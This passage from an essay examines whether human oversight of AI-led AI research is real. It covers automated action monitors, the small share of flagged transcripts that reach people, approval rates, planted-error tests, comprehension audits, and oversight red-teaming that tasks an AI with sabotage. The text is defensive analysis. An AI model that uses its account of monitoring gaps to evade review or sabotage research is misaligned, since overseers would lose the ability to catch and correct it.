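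At AL4, the human still "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", according to the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote. They point out that this doesn't require the human to understand anything. A researcher who studies Claude's results for a week before approving them and one who approves them unread would both meet the definition. The 26% therefore measures how much of Anthropic's research depends on this kind of approval, not how many of the approvals are binding.

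The rating has a similar problem, because Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Using Claude as the rater matters even if it isn't biased. If it tends to mistake a brief human instruction for close direction, every monthly figure will be too low by a similar amount, and people would have to re-rate a sample themselves to find out.

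Monitoring at Anthropic depends on AI in the same way. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most urgent cases then go to people.

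Fifty cases a week are few enough for people to read properly, but they are only one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which would mean that people see about one in every one to two million overall. People may judge these cases very well, but AI systems have chosen which ones they see. To find out what the monitors miss, someone would have to read transcripts that no monitor had flagged.

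Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was at a stage where people manage by exception, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, and step in when something draws their attention. This fits the AL4 definition if a person approves the final result and looks at the steps only when there is a warning. No one approves the steps without a warning.

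OpenAI measures how often people intervene in its agents' work. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reports that people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. That is a sign of real involvement, since an inattentive supervisor wouldn't intervene so often. However, Bodkin and colleagues note that the measure doesn't distinguish between interventions by people who understand the agent's plan and see a flaw in it, and interventions made because the program has crashed. If the rate falls next year, the agents may have improved, or their supervisors may have stopped looking closely.

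METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic's claims about speed. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic redacted much of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details could help others go faster. A similar report on human review would need fewer redactions, because publishing how often reviewers properly read what they approved wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

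### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests and five of them are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves 99.5%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. An outsider couldn't reliably tell these two reviewers apart by their approval rates, because the next thousand requests might contain two bad ones or none. A third reviewer who refused five requests at random to look careful would also approve 99.5%, but would catch an average of one bad request per 40 batches of 1,000.

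The approval rate mostly reflects how good the requests are. It can change because the AI has become better or worse, even if the reviewer has not changed. The same applies to other figures that supervisors of AI might publish, such as the share of permission prompts they accept.

An organisation can test a reviewer by planting errors. It mixes, for example, 20 requests with known faults into the ordinary ones, and if the reviewer approves any of them, it withdraws them before they take effect. A perfect reviewer would refuse all 20, an inattentive one would refuse none, and one who notices half of all such faults would refuse about ten. That last reviewer has only about a one-in-a-million chance of refusing all 20. The test can also show whether anyone obeys the refusals.

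The main weakness is that planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches 20 misspelled variable names might miss a subtle flaw in training data. Nobody can plant a fault that people don't yet know how to recognise, so even a good score justifies only limited confidence. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI to sabotage research and checks whether the company's oversight systems detect it. They object that the proposal emphasises automated oversight and doesn't show whether the people involved understand the work. A company could, however, test its human reviewers in the same exercise.

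### Does approval require understanding?

The 2024 Beijing statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. As Bodkin and colleagues quote it, the statement requires "explicit human approval and assistance" whenever an AI system copies or improves itself.

Field and colleagues leave out the word "assistance" when they quote the statement, but the word matters because approval alone requires very little of people. An AI could design, train and test its successor, and one person could satisfy an approval rule by pressing a button at the end. If people also have to assist, some part of the work must depend on them. The statement sets no minimum for that part, so a company could still meet the requirement with a token human contribution. Research at AL4 could nominally satisfy the rule, but research at AL5 would clearly break it because the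 AI would deploy its own improvements without any human involvement.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a company that wants to honour the statement must show that its staff understand what they approve. They propose a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and asks the people responsible to explain it.

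The auditor prepares without telling the team, then gives them short notice of a meeting that might last 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Team members can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, and that they are familiar with the results. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The auditor also looks for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it, rather than learning it just before the meeting.

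The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the company must pause development of the work and the release, even internally, of any system that depends on it until the team can explain the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company must not punish individuals for a poor result, since that would encourage them to bluff.

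A company wouldn't need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a team would fail in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 25%, the company would need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and at 5% it would need 90. Bodkin and colleagues propose a first trial of about 22 audits over three months, which wouldn't bind the company to stop anything. The trial would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150.

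No leading AI company has tried this, so it is unclear whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. The auditors might also depend on the company for money or access. But the proposal improves on most other measures because it tests the reviewers' knowledge directly and attaches a consequence to the result. For example, it would have detected the Anthropic employee's confusion on one of the days when nothing made sense to them.

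A comprehension audit has a more basic limit in a takeoff. The standard doesn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can yet do so. OpenBrain's staff could in principle give a perfect account of how they trained Agent-4 and still not know what its goals are. The audit can establish that people understand how they built a system, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good decision to use it.

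### What would keep the checking real

Sampling finds common failures but tends to miss rare ones, as the earlier example of 1,000 daily changes showed. If one contribution in 1,000 is dangerous, 22 random audits have about a 2% chance of including it. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the work that looks riskiest, but they need to know what risky work looks like, and the projects that merge AI-written tests unread may have misjudged this. Sampling therefore works well for checking the review process but poorly for approving a single decision as important as the internal deployment of a new model.

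AI-assisted review helps most when the AI reports a specific fault. If it reports that line 40 switches off a security check, a person can look at line 40. A report that nothing is wrong gives the person nothing specific to check. One objection to AI-assisted review is that, with thousands of changes, most approvals will rest on reports of this second kind. Evidence from public projects also suggests that AI review doesn't always speed up merging. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), changes written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were about 21% less likely to merge at any given time than changes without a Copilot review. For human-written changes, the likelihood was about 4% higher with a Copilot review. These are only correlations, and the bots' changes may have been worse. A company could get a better idea of what an AI reviewer misses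 by testing it on planted errors before relying on its reports that nothing is wrong.

A safety case also reduces how much people must read, by setting out the few claims on which a decision depends. A board that could never read the code might be able to check ten claims and the evidence for each. But a missing claim is harder to notice than a false one, especially for a board that knows the system only through its safety case. Researchers have sketched a safety case for using powerful, possibly misaligned AIs under strict controls, but Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated one. Until someone does, a safety case can help people organise their doubts about such a model, but it can't replace understanding the model.

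The most direct remedy for overload is to slow the output to a rate that people can read. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have set a target for review alongside its target for merged changes, as they recommend. For AI research, Lifland and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research and a compulsory delay before a new model may work on AI research. Reviewers could use the delay to test the model before it starts building its successor. The obvious objection is that developers who slow down could fall behind a rival, though companies did accept delays of weeks in 2026.

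More time helps only if reviewers can use it. Reviewers who have too much to read will do better with an extra month. Those who lack the skill may also catch up if they spend the month learning how the system works. But if the work is beyond any human expert, even a year might not be enough. Reviewers would then fail any honest comprehension audit, and the company would have to either leave the system unused or rely on another AI's judgment that it is safe.
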